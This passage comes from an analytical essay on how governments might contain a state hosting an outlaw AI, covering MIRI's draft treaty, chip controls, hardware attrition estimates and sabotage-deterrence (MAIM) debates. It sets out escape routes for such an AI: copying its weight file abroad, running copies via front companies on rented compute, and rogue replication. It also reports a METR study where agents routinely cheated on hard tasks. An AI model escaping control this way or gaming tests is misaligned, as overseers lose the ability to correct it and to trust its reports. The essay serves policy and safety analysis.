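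Even if China joined the treaty, it could block action later. MIRI's draft treaty sets up an executive council, at first only the United States and China, that decides by consensus, including on surprise inspections of suspected sites. Each could therefore obstruct action, as Russia and China have in the UN committee on Iran. The draft partly limits this problem by letting any member act alone against a dangerous project and having the council review the action afterwards.

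AI accelerators are also easier to control at their source than most of the goods that sanctioned states smuggle. Nvidia designs most of them, and TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced ones. The special memory they use comes mainly from two or three companies. Scher and colleagues propose that inspectors follow every new accelerator from the factory to a registered data centre. Members would need special permission to sell accelerators, or other chips made at 28 nanometres or below, to outsiders. Nobody has tried anything so thorough against Russia, whose suppliers could buy most chips from ordinary distributors.

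This would do little about accelerators that companies have already sold. Epoch AI's middle estimate is that smugglers alone had taken several hundred thousand H100-equivalents to China by the end of 2025, and a host could look for sellers there. The draft treaty would have intelligence agencies search for existing chips using power consumption, supply records and informants. It would also forbid anyone in a member state to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored site.

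Sixteen H100s at 40 per cent of peak speed would need about 20 years to train a model like DeepSeek-R1, so the limit is a real obstacle to training, but it does little to prevent a state from running an AI that already exists. The limit allows two servers with eight H100s each, which together have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, enough to hold a model with a trillion parameters (the numbers that a model learns in training) at one byte each. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their plan focuses on training, and write that once someone has trained an AI that can do catastrophic harm just by running, governments would have to control its use as well, with much more invasive measures. Governments facing an outlaw host would already be in that position.

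### What might make isolation harder

The AI itself is a file that, with a trillion parameters at one byte each, would take up a terabyte. It would fit on a portable drive, or could be copied over a one-gigabit-per-second internet connection in a little over two hours. An embargo could block shipments of accelerators to the host country, but to stop the file from leaving, governments would also have to cut every data link and search every traveller.

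Unlike anything else in this trade, an AI can be copied and run in several countries at once. Fuel that a tanker unloads at Nampo is only in North Korea. If the AI had already sent copies abroad, isolating the host would not get rid of it, although the copies would lack a government's protection. Police could shut down any copy they found, but a copy on two servers might be very hard to find.

The hardware inside the host country would also keep running after the borders closed. Suppose the host has 10,000 accelerators and can replace none of those that fail:

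accelerators left after five years = 10,000 × (1 − share that fails each year)⁵

If 5 per cent of the chips failed each year, about 7,700 would be left. At 10 per cent, about 5,900 would be left, which could still train a model like DeepSeek-R1 in about 20 days if they were H100s. These failure rates are assumptions. *Story of Two GPUs* (2025) analyses two and a half years of errors on 1,168 Nvidia accelerators, but a restart often clears an error, so the errors can't all be counted as dead chips. A host could lose more chips than a normal operator because Nvidia does not service smuggled machines.

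The host would need only 500 to 1,000 accelerators a year to make up those losses, or 63 to 125 servers, which would cost $63 million to $125 million at the Chinese price. Even the few servers that reached Russia in 2026 might have replaced much of what was lost. Other governments could wear down such a cluster only by stopping almost every shipment.

Better software could also more than make up for the lost hardware. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. After five years at that pace, training the same model would take 1/243 of the original computing power, so the 5,900 surviving accelerators could do the work of about 1.4 million at the start. A host could hardly match this pace, which depends on thousands of researchers elsewhere, and the draft treaty would ban much of their work. But an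 efficiency gain of just 12 per cent a year by the host would offset a 10 per cent annual loss of chips.

An AI could also earn money online, as North Korea's remote workers do, and rent computing power in other countries. MIRI's draft treaty would bar shipments of accelerators to outsiders but would let outsiders rent them inside member states under supervision, though it suggests that members could ban this too. Supervisors would mainly look for large training runs. Scher and colleagues say that checking whether someone is creating a new AI is much easier than checking that an existing one is doing nothing dangerous. A front company might therefore rent accelerators and run a copy of the outlaw AI on them until the provider found out.

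Researchers call it "rogue replication" when an AI copies itself to computers outside its developers' control and keeps itself running there. It is still uncertain whether AI agents could do this unaided, but they have shown some willingness to break rules. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* describes a 2026 study by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, of whether AI agents could start unauthorised copies inside the companies that make them. The agents routinely tried to cheat on METR's hardest tasks, often in elaborate ways that METR thinks people would not consider. 80,000 Hours blames training that rewards an AI for convincing people it has solved a problem. Cheating on a test is much easier than running a business under false identities for years.

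The host state's officials could open bank accounts, meet brokers and replace broken servers for the AI, as North Korean officials already do for their hackers and programmers. An outlaw AI might therefore survive with a state's help well before it could survive alone.

Sanctions would also take time to work. Russia's imports of banned goods were still falling, relative to other goods, almost two years after the invasion, and Iran kept collecting money for oil already at sea even under the 2026 blockade. MIRI's draft sets much shorter deadlines, such as 24 hours to admit inspectors to a suspected site. MIRI worries that AI systems doing their own research could produce a far more capable AI within months or a few years, which might be before ordinary sanctions had much effect.

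### Force instead of sanctions

Governments that feared such rapid progress might use force much sooner than they did against Iran's nuclear programme. According to MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky called in 2023 for an international moratorium whose members would be willing to destroy a rogue data centre in a non-member country by airstrike. Under the draft treaty, members would use force as a last resort, after sanctions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council, but could skip these steps in an emergency. The draft cites the Israeli and American strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 as a precedent.

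In "Superintelligence Strategy" (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang rely more on the threat of sabotage than on a treaty. They argue that no great power would let a rival build a superintelligence alone, and that states would sabotage each other's projects to prevent this. They call this standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, add that the largest data centres are easy targets because they cost billions, give off a lot of heat and are hard to build underground.

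That reasoning holds for a host with a large cluster, but much less well for an AI running on a few servers. Those servers give off no more heat than an ordinary office building, and other copies of the AI may exist.

Critics doubt that the threat of sabotage would work even between great powers. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, questions the comparison with nuclear deterrence. He and Delaney have argued that victims may not know who sabotaged them and that retaliation is less certain. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that neither matters, because a state sabotages a project to stop it, not to answer an attack. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues that governments cannot see a rival's progress well enough to know when to act. This problem would be worse with a state hosting an outlaw AI, because a finished AI gives outsiders less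 to observe than a huge training project.

The objection that best fits a host comes from Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr of RAND, an American think tank. Their paper *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025) points out that a state that gives up its AI project loses about as much as one whose project is destroyed, so the threat of sabotage may not persuade it to stop. A host could similarly decide to keep the AI until someone bombed it. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat would still force a rival to spend heavily on protection, and that a rival that ignored repeated warnings would make its intentions clear. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) also finds it implausible that such threats could halt AI progress permanently, though they might slow it.

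Delaney estimates that the theory has about a 25 per cent chance of holding. He gets this by multiplying three probabilities: a 70 per cent chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it powerless, a 60 per cent chance that China would then sabotage the project enough to delay it by six months, and a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down. The estimate does not apply directly to a state hosting an outlaw AI, because a small state would have much less power to resist than the United States, unless it had nuclear weapons.

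### A host with nuclear weapons

The United States and Israel have bombed Iran, which has no nuclear weapons, but neither has bombed Russia or a nuclear-armed North Korea. Nuclear weapons may not fully explain why North Korea has been spared, since it can also shell Seoul with conventional artillery, but they would make any government hesitate before bombing a data centre near Pyongyang.

Nuclear weapons do not deter every attack. Ukrainian drones have hit refineries and data centres in Russia without a nuclear response. But Ukraine was already fighting for its survival, whereas a coalition that attacked a nuclear-armed host would be starting a war. The host might well not answer a limited strike with nuclear weapons, because doing so would risk its own destruction. But the attackers could not be sure of that, particularly if they thought the AI was influencing the host's decisions.

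They would probably begin with less visible measures. Delaney ranks the options from cyberattacks, through covert sabotage and assassinations, to missile strikes and nuclear weapons, and thinks the later ones much less likely. *Against racing to AGI* warns of a dangerously unstable situation if AI projects became so hard to hack or sabotage that only the threat of missiles was left. A host could deliberately create this situation. Delaney suggests that countries that want sabotage to stay limited should build data centres far from military bases and cities. A host that wanted to deter an attack would do the opposite, perhaps putting its servers next to a nuclear command post.

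A naval blockade would be risky for the same reason, and less effective against a host like North Korea, which has land borders with China and Russia. The coalition would then depend mostly on export controls, financial sanctions and cyberattacks, and on whether China was willing to close its border.
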